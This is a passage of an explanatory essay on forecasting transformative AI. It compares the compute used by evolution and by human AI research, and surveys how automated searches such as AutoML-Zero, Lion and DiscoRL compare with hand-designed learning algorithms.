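Engineers built aeroplanes without reproducing most of the abilities of birds. A sceptic in the 1890s could have listed many things that birds did and machines couldn't, such as soaring for long distances without flapping, keeping their balance in the air and growing new feathers. Few people then understood how soaring worked.

Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, uses this case to argue that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI is difficult to build. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough, brains would still be complex and efficient. A much larger brain would need more energy, make it harder to move about and have trouble getting through the birth canal. A longer childhood would make an animal more likely to be eaten before it could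 reproduce. Natural selection was already testing millions of individuals, so finding clever refinements took no extra search. Some of the brain's structure may only keep an animal's motives directed towards reproduction, without adding to its ability.

This suggests that researchers can also avoid evolution's search by stopping early with a worse design and using more computation to train it. Making the design ten times larger and giving it ten times as much training would raise the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing to 10^26, which is still fifteen orders of magnitude below Cotra's total for evolution. If Kokotajlo's supposition is right, accepting a poor design takes far less computation than continuing to search for a good one.

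He claims that more power increases the number of designs that would work, so inventors need fewer insights to find one. He doesn't claim that every failed design would work if someone made it bigger. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

Kokotajlo guessed that the critical quantity for flight was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and then had a research assistant collect historical data. The ratio had improved steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He concluded that the Wright brothers' insights and wind-tunnel experiments determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

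The argument works against critics who only list features of the brain that AI lacks, but it is much weaker as a reason to expect AI soon. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and would like to see a study of many such inventions. He guessed about engines before seeing the data, but he already knew that aeroplanes had succeeded. Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging precedent. Fusion powers stars, and physicists have long known that it needs high temperature and pressure, yet decades of research have not produced a commercial power plant. Flight may also be an easier problem than intelligence, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, whereas only one species has reached human-level intelligence.

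To illustrate brute force, he imagined that very powerful engines would allow a crude U-shaped craft with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity. He later acknowledged that a low centre of gravity does not stabilise such a craft, so even with those engines, somebody would still have had to solve the problem of control.

The comparison is hard to test on AI itself. The optimist in Kokotajlo's essay expects human-level AI within a few years of developers being able to train a brain-sized network for a human lifetime, which is roughly the idea behind the lifetime anchor. According to Epoch AI, Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its language model PaLM, more than a brain uses while growing up. But PaLM had 540 billion parameters, and the brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, so Google had trained a much smaller network on much more experience. Kokotajlo deliberately left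 "size" and "training time" undefined, and whether developers had reached his milestone in 2022 depends on which of them one counts.

### Learning from less data

Sceptics need to show that AI requires some property of the brain and that researchers won't find a way to provide it soon. The most promising candidate is data efficiency, or how much a learner learns from each example.

People speak at about 2.5 words per second in conversation, a figure Cotra uses to estimate how fast a model must run. A child who heard speech at that rate for ten hours a day would hear 33 million words a year, and 330 million by age ten. Real children hear much less. Developers now commonly train large language models on more than ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is over 20,000 times as much language as the child in this example would hear.

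If researchers had a learning algorithm as good as a child's, they presumably wouldn't need so much text. But the ratio measures how much text developers use, which may be far more than a model needs for any one skill. Developers add text because it is available and improves the result. A large model also learns dozens of languages, and more law, medicine and programming than any one person knows. A fairer ratio would count only the text a model needs to match a ten-year-old's command of one language, and it would be smaller.

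Another reply is that children don't start from nothing, since natural selection has already given their brains a useful structure. This may well explain much of the difference, but it doesn't show that researchers have matched evolution, because that structure came from the evolutionary search their work is supposed to replace.

Children also cannot inherit anything like the contents of a training set. Ten trillion tokens of English text take up roughly 40 terabytes, about 50,000 times as much as the genome, so whatever children inherit must help mainly by letting them learn more from their experience.

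Children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, which a word count leaves out, so the total gap in data is smaller than the gap in language. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak, so a learner can evidently do without much of this extra experience.

Kokotajlo makes the strongest case he can for the sceptics, partly from Cotra's reasoning. A transformative system would have to do tasks such as managing a company or leading an army, for which there are few examples to learn from. A slow learner would make many damaging mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it acquired them. Researchers have tried for decades to make learning more efficient. Larger networks do learn more from each example, but if the trend continues, networks a few orders of magnitude larger will still learn less efficiently than people. Searching for a better algorithm by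 computer might take far too many trials, given how long evolution took.

He considers this a good argument but isn't convinced by it. He made up some of its claims because they would be persuasive if true, and he suspects a few are false. Someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would need to match birds' energy efficiency and control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need that efficiency, and inventors soon achieved the control.

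Later developments have weakened both halves of the sceptics' case. In 2021 researchers built EfficientZero, a program that learned to play many Atari games at about human level from two hours of play each, by learning a model of each game and using it to plan. Cotra had counted the absence of such quick learning against her genome anchor. EfficientZero came fairly close to it, although it had to learn each game separately. Language models learn far less efficiently than children, but they now complete tasks that take skilled people hours. Inefficient training is practical partly because developers can train a model once and run many copies of it, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

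The sceptics' argument is still reasonable for work where experience is scarce. A developer can pay for a larger network or a longer training run, but can't buy a thousand examples of how a particular company fares over the next decade. A model might make up for the missing examples by applying what it learned elsewhere, as an experienced manager does in a new job. If it can't, researchers will need a learning algorithm closer in quality to the brain's, and more computation will help only if they can use it to find one.

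## Has automated search found better learning algorithms than researchers have?

A program can run the outer loop without a person choosing each candidate. If automated searches found better learning algorithms than researchers do, forecasters would have less reason to rely on human insight. If they failed even with a lot of computation, that would suggest researchers contribute something hard to replace. The test is imperfect because people have set up every search so far.

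### Byrnes's case for human design

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes argued that automated design works best for algorithms that run quickly enough for a computer to try them millions of times and are too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier fits this description because it can label thousands of pictures a second and has to cope with the shapes and colours of everything people photograph. One trial of a learning algorithm, however, may occupy a supercomputer for weeks. Byrnes also thought people could write such an algorithm themselves, because the principles behind learning were simple and general, such as the tendency of things to be made of other things.

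Slow trials also limit how much information a search can gather. If each candidate takes months to evaluate, the program might collect only dozens of bits in a reasonable time, which is enough to adjust a few settings but not to design an unfamiliar algorithm. Byrnes expected programmers in that position to look at each result, think about what went wrong and run small tests.

Byrnes also expected human-designed algorithms to run faster than ones found by search, possibly by orders of magnitude, because people who understand an algorithm can fit it to the hardware. Suppose a search produces a huge network that has to sort a list as part of its learning, and the programmers don't know this. The network will sort the list through matrix multiplications, which takes far more computation than ordinary sorting code.

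The record in 2021 seemed to support Byrnes, who wrote that people had invented, understood and programmed "every learning algorithm you've ever heard of". AlphaStar's learning algorithm combined many components, and people had written all of them, except perhaps the values of some adjustable settings. Byrnes was aware of research on meta-learning, in which a program learns how to learn. As far as he knew, the researchers were mostly tuning human designs, and any exceptions had not produced leading results.

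### Searching for architectures

The first large searches looked for architectures and did not change the learning algorithm. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used one network to propose designs for another. Their program trained 12,800 image classifiers on 800 GPUs and rewarded the proposing network when a classifier did well. The best classifier misclassified 3.65% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its error rate was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best comparable human design. Esteban Real and colleagues later replaced the proposing network with an evolutionary search, and their AmoebaNet classifiers slightly outperformed the best hand-designed ones.

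These gains were small for the computation involved. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) notes that the early methods took thousands of GPU-days because they trained every candidate fully. Li and Talwalkar also tested how much a sophisticated search method improves on random search. They picked architectures at random, stopped training the unpromising ones early, and compared the best one with the published result of ENAS, a leading method. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error rate of 2.85% and ENAS 2.89%. On a test of predicting English text, where lower scores are better, ENAS scored 56.3 and random search 56.4. DARTS, a newer method, still beat this simple version of random search, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

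If random choices do almost as well as a sophisticated search, good designs must be common among the candidates. People made them common by limiting what the program could change. They usually fixed the overall layout of the network and let the program design one small block, which the network then repeated. For the text test, each step in the block used one of a handful of familiar functions. Much of the credit for the result therefore belongs to the people who chose what could vary. The quality of the results is also uncertain. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 papers from leading conferences that introduced new search methods, and none supplied everything another team would need to reproduce its results exactly.

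David So and colleagues at Google had more practical success by starting from the Transformer, the hand-designed architecture behind most language models. Their Evolved Transformer (2019) needed 37.6% fewer parameters to translate as well as a large standard Transformer. In 2021 they let a program rearrange more basic operations, and the resulting architecture, Primer, cut the computation needed to train a 500-million-parameter language model by about a factor of four. Most of the gain came from two simple changes, one of which was to square the output of a common function inside the network. Nvidia later used the squared function in its Nemotron-4 language models, which are still Transformers.

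In Epoch AI's data, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a fourfold saving equals roughly 15 months of ordinary progress.

### Starting from an empty program

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the human choices that had made earlier searches easy. Each candidate was a short program with separate parts for setting up memory, making a prediction and learning from the correct answer. The team gave the search 65 mathematical operations of the kind students learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. The first programs were empty. In each cycle, the search picked about ten programs at random, copied the best one, usually with one random change, and deleted the oldest program.

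Good programs were extremely rare. On one of the easiest tasks, fitting a linear relationship, only about one random program in 10^7 did as well as a standard human method, even after the team had restricted the operations and program length. For some other trivial tasks, the figure was one in 10^12. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and it still succeeded on harder, nonlinear data, where random search found nothing.

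Its most striking result was backpropagation. When a candidate had to learn only one task, evolution produced a program with the answer hard-coded. Hard-coding no longer worked when a candidate had to learn 100 different tasks, and evolution produced a two-layer neural network with code that calculated gradients and learned from them. For this experiment the team allowed only the operations that such a network needs, which greatly narrowed the search toward that result.

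A later experiment removed the hint and ran on 10,000 processors for five days. The best program told two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures apart with 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a two-layer network that people had designed. The team tuned the human design with as much total computation as the search had used, so the comparison is fair. But two-layer networks were decades out of date. Li and Talwalkar's random search found networks that were over 97% accurate on all ten classes, because it could build on convolution, a human invention that applies the same small filter across a picture. The *AutoML-Zero* programs could not represent convolution.

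The experiment shows that blind variation can rediscover ideas that took people years to develop, at least when each trial is tiny. It provides no evidence that the search was about to surpass human researchers. People also had to work out what the winning code did and replace some accidental constants by hand before the program worked well on new tasks.

### VeLO, an optimizer made of a neural network

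Several teams then worked on the optimizer, the part of a learning algorithm that uses gradients to update the parameters. Most developers use Adam, a formula from 2014, or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum, and takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have been large.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaced the formula with a neural network. The researchers trained it on many kinds of small learning tasks using evolution strategies, the random-noise method, because ordinary gradients made this kind of training unstable. The work took about 4,000 months of computing on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. If each chip ran continuously at 10^14 FLOP/s, that is about 10^24 FLOP, as much as Cotra's estimate for a human upbringing.

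"VeLO: Training Versatile Learned Optimizers by Scaling Up" reports that VeLO, a learned optimizer, trained models faster than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 test tasks, and more than four times faster on about half of them. People supplied the structure of VeLO's network, its inputs (including the running averages that Adam uses), the training tasks and their order of difficulty.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested these claims on four larger tasks from an independent benchmark. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training error on one of the four tasks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its error measure was 0.105, against 0.047 for Adam. VeLO was also no faster, and its success depended on the number of training steps the user specified in advance,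 although its makers had said it needed no tuning. Rezk and colleagues suspected that the original test tasks had been too similar to those VeLO was trained on.

A learned optimizer can only justify the computation used to develop it by working on new problems. VeLO also supports Byrnes's point about speed. Metz and colleagues had to keep the part of VeLO that updates individual parameters tiny, with four units in each layer, because a simpler optimizer could otherwise take more steps in the same time.

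### Lion, step by step

Google researchers had better luck when they searched for an optimizer that people could read. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wrote AdamW as a short program and let evolution insert, delete and alter its lines, using 45 common mathematical functions. The result was Lion. For each parameter w, with gradient g and momentum m, it does the following:

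1. Mix the gradient with the momentum: c = 0.1g + 0.9m.
2. Keep only the sign of c, which is +1 or −1.
3. Subtract r × (sign of c + λw) from the parameter, where r is the step size and λ is a small number that pulls parameters towards zero.
4. Update the momentum: m becomes 0.01g + 0.99m.

Suppose the momentum is 0.5 and the new gradient is −2. Then c = −0.2 + 0.45 = 0.25, so Lion lowers the parameter by one step even though the latest gradient points the other way. With a gradient of −5, c would be −0.05, and Lion would raise the parameter by one step. Apart from the pull towards zero, every parameter moves by the same amount in each update. Lion stores only the momentum, so it needs less memory than Adam.

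Evolution did not write these four lines. Its program contained some functions that made no difference, and it calculated the sign indirectly, by dividing a number by the square root of its own square. It also updated the stored average v in two stages, with factors of about 0.9 and 1.1. The first stage gives 0.1g + 0.9v, and the second gives

−0.1g + 1.1 × (0.1g + 0.9v) = 0.01g + 0.99v

which is the single update in step 4. Chen and colleagues noticed these equivalences and rewrote the program.

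The search took about 3,000 days of computing on a 2017 TPU. Each trial lasted up to 20 minutes on one chip, which allowed roughly 200,000 full trials. The starting point mattered a great deal, since the best of more than two million randomly drawn programs was still much worse than AdamW. Evolution on whole programs also beat a search that tuned only AdamW's constants with four times as much computation, so it found more than better settings.

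Lion cut the computation needed to train some image classifiers by up to a factor of five, and to train an image generator by a factor of 2.3. Language models trained 1.5 to 2 times as fast with it on two small text datasets. In the largest language experiment, on 1.6 trillion tokens, models trained with Lion predicted text no better during training than those trained with the hand-designed alternative, though the finished models did slightly better on other tests. Google uses Lion in the system that predicts which search advertisements people will click.

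Lion's later record is mixed. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the abrupt jump between −1 and +1 in its updates can stop some models from settling on a solution, and researchers have proposed a smoother version. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also produced sign-based updates, which suggests that Lion was not a fluke, though that search judged optimizers on runs of only 500 steps. Researchers had already designed a sign-based optimizer, signSGD, several years before Lion, which differs mainly in how it handles momentum.

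Researchers have also kept improving optimizers by hand. In 2024, Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter language model. Researchers have therefore at least kept pace with automated search in designing optimizers for large language models.

### A rule for reinforcement learning

The best result for automated search so far comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards. The agent needs a rule for changing its behaviour after each experience. In most rules designed by people, the agent learns to predict its future reward and changes its behaviour when events turn out better or worse than predicted.

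*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that worked out both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction. The program found this learning rule in toy environments, but agents that used it could also learn Atari video games to some extent. Five years later, a larger team at Google DeepMind published a stronger version, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. The project page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), explains how it works.

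Each agent makes some extra predictions that have no meaning at the start. A second network, the meta-network, sets the targets that determine how the agents change their predictions and behaviour. The meta-network's parameters start out random, so the first agents learn nothing useful. The program trains many agents at once in different games, calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected their performance, and uses this result, the meta-gradient, to improve the meta-network. Over many rounds, the extra predictions became useful. Some came to anticipate large rewards, and others how undecided the agent would be about its next action.

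The team found one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and applied it unchanged to environments outside that set. They found another, Disco103, using a wider set of environments. On several difficult benchmarks, these rules beat the best existing ones or came close. The rules improved as the team added more environments to the search, and they worked for agents larger than those used in the search.

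DiscoRL took little experience to find. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure, puts the experience used to find Disco57's best rule at about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. The longest training run for one agent was 200 million steps, so the search used about as much experience as three full runs on each game. A researcher comparing a few variants by hand could easily use more. However, the count excludes the heavy computation for the meta-gradient and everything the team tried before the method worked.

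This is good evidence against Byrnes's argument about compute, at least where it applies. He gets his figure of dozens of bits by assuming that each long trial returns little more than a score. A meta-gradient shows how to change every number in the rule, just as backpropagation does for an ordinary network. The program can also calculate it long before an agent has finished learning.

People still made many of the design decisions. They chose the games and the measure of success, decided that agents should have a policy and a set of predictions, and designed the meta-network. The agents are ordinary neural networks that learn by gradient descent. DiscoRL replaced only the part of the algorithm that determines what to learn from experience.

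The team released the code along with Disco103, and other researchers have begun to use them. *GREMLIN* learned a new rule with 224.8 million steps, less than 1% of the experience used to learn Disco57. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with a hand-designed method in cooperative games, which are harder because each agent's partner is learning too. Both projects show that outsiders can use the work, but neither repeats the original search at full size. It is also unclear whether meta-gradients are the best approach, since Goldie, Wang and colleagues complain of a "severe lack of comparison" between the alternatives (*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, 2025).

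### Language models that propose the changes

*AutoML-Zero* evolved programs by changing them at random, and nearly all random changes make a program worse. Since 2023, several teams have let a language model propose the changes. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its loop, in which the system keeps a population of programs, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an automatic test scores the results.

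AlphaEvolve users have to supply instructions, a starting program and a test, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. Writing the test can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months refining their goals, because they only discovered what they had failed to specify when they saw the system's answers.

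The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that Google's AlphaEvolve has found new mathematical constructions and better code for scheduling data centres, designing circuits and multiplying matrices. Google says the scheduling rule recovers about 0.7% of its computing resources, and that the faster matrix code cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. These savings are substantial at Google's scale, but AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's existing learning algorithm slightly rather than finding a better one.

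Other teams have obtained similar results with their own systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source program that can use freely available language models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Because anyone can inspect and run it, its results support the general method better than further reports from Google would.

Teams working on machine learning itself have found that the language model needs guidance. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026) uses a language model to search for better layer widths in image classifiers. Systems that only prompt a model can waste trials on networks whose layers don't fit together, so the project first trained its model on a large set of valid designs. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) argues that most such systems wrongly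 treat all parts of the search space alike. It divides the space by meaning and adapts its proposals to the task. Both projects added human-designed structure to the search, which *AutoML-Zero* had tried to minimize.

### What a search for a human-level learner might take

Each trial in the searches above took little compute. To show what the searches imply for the forecasts, this table gives the total compute they would have needed if each trial had required a simulated upbringing of 10^24 FLOP, Cotra's figure for one human brain. For DiscoRL, the table counts experience equal to one of the longest training runs as one trial.

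| Search | Trials | What it produced | FLOP if each trial took 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL (Disco57) | 171 | Part of a reinforcement learning rule | 2 × 10^26 |
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | An image classifier's architecture | 10^28 |
| Lion | about 200,000 | A change to an existing optimizer | 2 × 10^29 |
| *AutoML-Zero* | about 10^13 | A small network and its way of learning | 10^37 |

The *AutoML-Zero* figure assumes that the search kept up its stated speed of at least 2,000 programs per second on each of 10,000 processors for five days. It is too high for a sensible search, which could reject most bad candidates long before it finished evaluating them. All the figures are also too low, because none of the four searches was looking for anything as difficult as a human-level learner. They can't predict how many trials such a search would need, but comparing them is still useful. The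 search that began with almost nothing from people needed nearly eight orders of magnitude more trials than the one that began with AdamW. DiscoRL needed very few because it had both a human-designed framework and a gradient.

Cotra gave her genome anchor a low weight partly because earlier two-level searches had disappointed. When she discussed this with Filan, he mentioned HyperNEAT, in which evolution designs a small network that sets the connections of a large one, much as a genome directs the growth of a brain. He loved the idea but thought it almost certainly didn't work. DiscoRL is a two-level search that did work, so that reason for a low weight is weaker than it was in 2020. But rewards in a video game usually arrive within seconds or minutes, whereas the genome anchor assumes feedback that takes years.

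### Will search overtake hand design?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known reason to expect that automated search will find better learning algorithms than researchers have. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he recalled how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision tried to build their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did much better. He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for finding good solutions.

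Jeff Clune applied a similar argument to the whole of AI research in *AI-GAs* (2019). He observed that learned solutions had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, such as the features used in image recognition. He expected the same to happen to architectures, learning algorithms and eventually the environments in which AI systems train. He thought either the manual or the automated route might reach general AI first, and that researchers were neglecting the automated one. The DiscoRL results led Oh and colleagues to suggest similarly that automated methods which scale with data and computation may come to lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms.

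Sceptics can accept all of these results but explain them differently. Most of the successful searches covered a small region that people had already found promising, or started from a strong human design. The language models in AlphaEvolve and its successors were trained on human code and research papers, so their proposals draw on what people already know. On this reading, automated search extends human research, and its success is little evidence about what computation could do alone. A team could test this explanation by running the same search with a language model trained without any machine learning research and comparing the results.

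The sceptics describe the present record accurately, but Sutton could reply that he expects human knowledge to help in the short run. They disagree about what happens as computation grows, and that depends heavily on how much computation each trial takes. A game of chess or Go takes a program little computation, so it can play millions. A learning algorithm for large models has to be tested on large models, because small tests are an unreliable substitute. In the search for Lion, Chen and colleagues checked candidates on tasks about 500 times larger than those in the search. In half of their runs, the programs stopped improving on the larger tasks early, while their scores on the small ones continued to rise. More computation would have made those runs worse without a better test.

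DiscoRL is the strongest evidence for Sutton and Clune's view, because its rules improved as the search used more environments, and they also worked in new ones. The evidence would be more persuasive if a similar search found a better way to train large language models, where researchers have concentrated their efforts and a single full trial can take months.

### How far Byrnes's claim survives

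Byrnes's statement that no known learning algorithm came from automated search is no longer true. Lion is in commercial use, and DiscoRL has produced the leading results that he said earlier attempts lacked. The statement was a little too strong even in 2021, because *AutoML-Zero* had already rediscovered backpropagation and DiscoRL's forerunner had produced a working learning rule.

His explanation has held up better than his statement. Lion fits the view that learning algorithms rest on simple principles, because the program, once people had tidied it up, was a few lines that somebody could have written by hand. DiscoRL fits that view badly, because its rule is a neural network that nobody designed in detail, and researchers had to study it afterwards to learn what its predictions meant. His argument about how much compute search needs still applies to searches that can only score finished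 candidates, but much less to searches that use a meta-gradient.

He mainly wanted to deny that a general AI would be designed chiefly by automated search, with people unable to say how it learns. Nothing so far contradicts him. The published methods for training leading language models still rely on Transformers, backpropagation and optimizers that people designed, and the only search meant to avoid such human designs produced a two-layer network.

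## How much computation does human research itself use?

Before a large training run, researchers train many small networks to compare designs, and they drop most of their ideas. Cotra's neural network anchors estimate the computation for one training run and leave out these experiments, but her evolution total of 10^41 FLOP includes the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals that left no descendants. For a fair comparison, we have to add the computation used in researchers' experiments to the neural network estimates.

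### Experiments and final training runs

OpenAI has the best public figures of any company. Epoch AI estimated its 2024 spending from press reports about documents shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training and, on Epoch AI's reading of an ambiguous figure, $2 billion on compute for research. Outsiders don't know how the company distinguishes the two, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D). It estimated separately that the final training runs of the released models cost about $500 million, or a tenth of the total. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and other R&D.

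GPT-4.5 makes up most of the $500 million. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives roughly $400 million, and the top gives $1.2 billion. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, final runs would account for only about a quarter of R&D compute spending.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these figures with the estimated cost of each company's final training runs. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

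| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

MiniMax may have needed fewer experiments because it learned from other companies' results. A company behind the leaders can read their papers or train on their models' output, and Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's report that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. In that case, part of MiniMax's outer loop ran on other companies' computers. But Z.ai was also behind the leaders and spent about as large a share on experiments as OpenAI did, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

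Denain and Wu also warn that spending is an imperfect measure of computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail, wait for one another or need debugging. OpenAI's experiments cost nine times as much as its final runs, but if they used chips half as efficiently, they performed only about five times as many operations.

Including other R&D computation, in the same proportion to training as at OpenAI, multiplies the computation for a training run by about ten. Cotra's central estimate of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would become 3 × 10^35, and the saving relative to evolution would shrink from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 5.5. But the ratio can change from one model to the next. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5 in its final training run, but probably more in total, since OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about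 $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Spending has grown even faster at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The filing doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

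### A ceiling on the whole search

One company's spending in one year is only a small part of the search. Every new model builds on experiments from earlier years and on work at other companies and universities. Adding up all of that computation would be hard, but we can calculate an upper limit, because AI researchers can't have used more computation than the world's AI chips could perform.

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) at the end of 2025. Its median estimates add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the top speed of an H100 as about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, using 8-bit numbers. Running all these chips at top speed for a year would give:

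6.1 × 10^6 chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^29 FLOP

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a single training run was Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. The five developers could have repeated that run more than 700 times in a year.

Some AI research happens elsewhere, so a safer limit includes every AI chip in the world. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These could perform about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP in a year. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If it had also tripled in every earlier year, all earlier years combined would add another 50%, for a total of about 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

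This total leaves out some minor chip designers, but it is much too high as an estimate of the compute used for research. Chips never run at top speed all year, and companies had not yet installed millions of those sold. Companies also use many of their chips to serve customers or to choose which posts people see on social media. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users.

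Even this generous total is about 50 billion times (nearly eleven orders of magnitude) smaller than Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for evolution. Counting the researchers' brains makes little difference. If a million people had worked on AI, the computation their brains did while growing up would add 10^30 FLOP on Cotra's figures, and the total would still be more than ten orders of magnitude below evolution's.

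Two facts limit what this shows about researchers. First, people disagree about whether present AI systems are transformative, so the total covers only the computation behind what researchers have achieved so far, and they may need far more to build transformative AI. Second, present systems learned from text that people wrote, and evolution had already produced those people's brains. The ceiling supports the narrower claim that researchers, starting from human text, reached present abilities with far less computation than evolution used.

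Researchers could run few full-length trials of new designs. If each test required a simulated upbringing of 10^24 FLOP, the five developers' chips could run about 400,000 tests a year, and only if the companies stopped serving customers. The search that produced Lion, a small change to an existing optimizer, used about half that many trials. Researchers therefore depend on tests much shorter than a full upbringing.

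Buying more chips won't soon remove this limit. If the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips tripled every year, it would take about 23 years to reach 10^41 FLOP per year. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue for long without a transformation of the economy, because annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion.

### What the experiments have bought

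We can measure part of the return on this research as algorithmic progress, but estimates of its rate vary widely. Cotra assumed 30% a year, which would halve the computation needed for a given result every 2.6 years and reduce it about 14-fold in a decade. Epoch AI's later data show a roughly threefold improvement each year, which would halve the computation every seven or eight months and reduce it about 59,000-fold in a decade.

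Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the models that people compare. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the largest improvements save more computation at larger scales. One was the replacement of LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with Transformers. Another was DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule for dividing a training budget between a larger network and more text, which replaced the rule that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2020.

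Suppose a new architecture halves the computation needed for a training run of 10^20 FLOP, and that its advantage doubles each time the run becomes ten times larger. At 10^25 FLOP, it cuts the computation by a factor of 64. Someone who tests it only on small models will correctly report a modest gain, even though the architecture is indispensable to a company training the largest models.

On this account, developers who kept training at the largest scale they could afford gained a factor in the tens of thousands from better algorithms. Smaller developers gained at a rate much closer to that of hardware progress. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computation per dollar each year, which matches Cotra's estimate for algorithms. Her figure could therefore have seemed reasonable to a forecaster who looked at small models, but it would have seemed far too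 low to one who looked at the largest.

This makes it harder to credit the whole gain to human ingenuity. People invented the Transformer, but developers got most of its benefit by buying enough chips to train very large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that limits on compute would also make such improvements harder to discover, since small experiments don't reveal them. If developers can no longer increase the size of their training runs, algorithmic progress may also slow, even if the same researchers work just as hard.

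### Can better ideas replace experiments?

A good researcher can avoid some experiments by thinking. She may see from theory that a design will fail, or answer a question with a small test instead of a large one. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another.

Suppose the price of chips halves relative to researchers' wages, and a lab adjusts its mix of chips and researchers to do the same research for the least money. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 2, the lab will use four times as much compute per researcher (2^2). If σ is 0.5, it will use only about 1.4 times as much (2^0.5). If σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions and the mix doesn't change.

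A standard formula combines research compute K and labour L into a single measure of research effort, F:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, between zero and one. The next table shows how research effort changes if the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and a laboratory gains much more labour but no compute.

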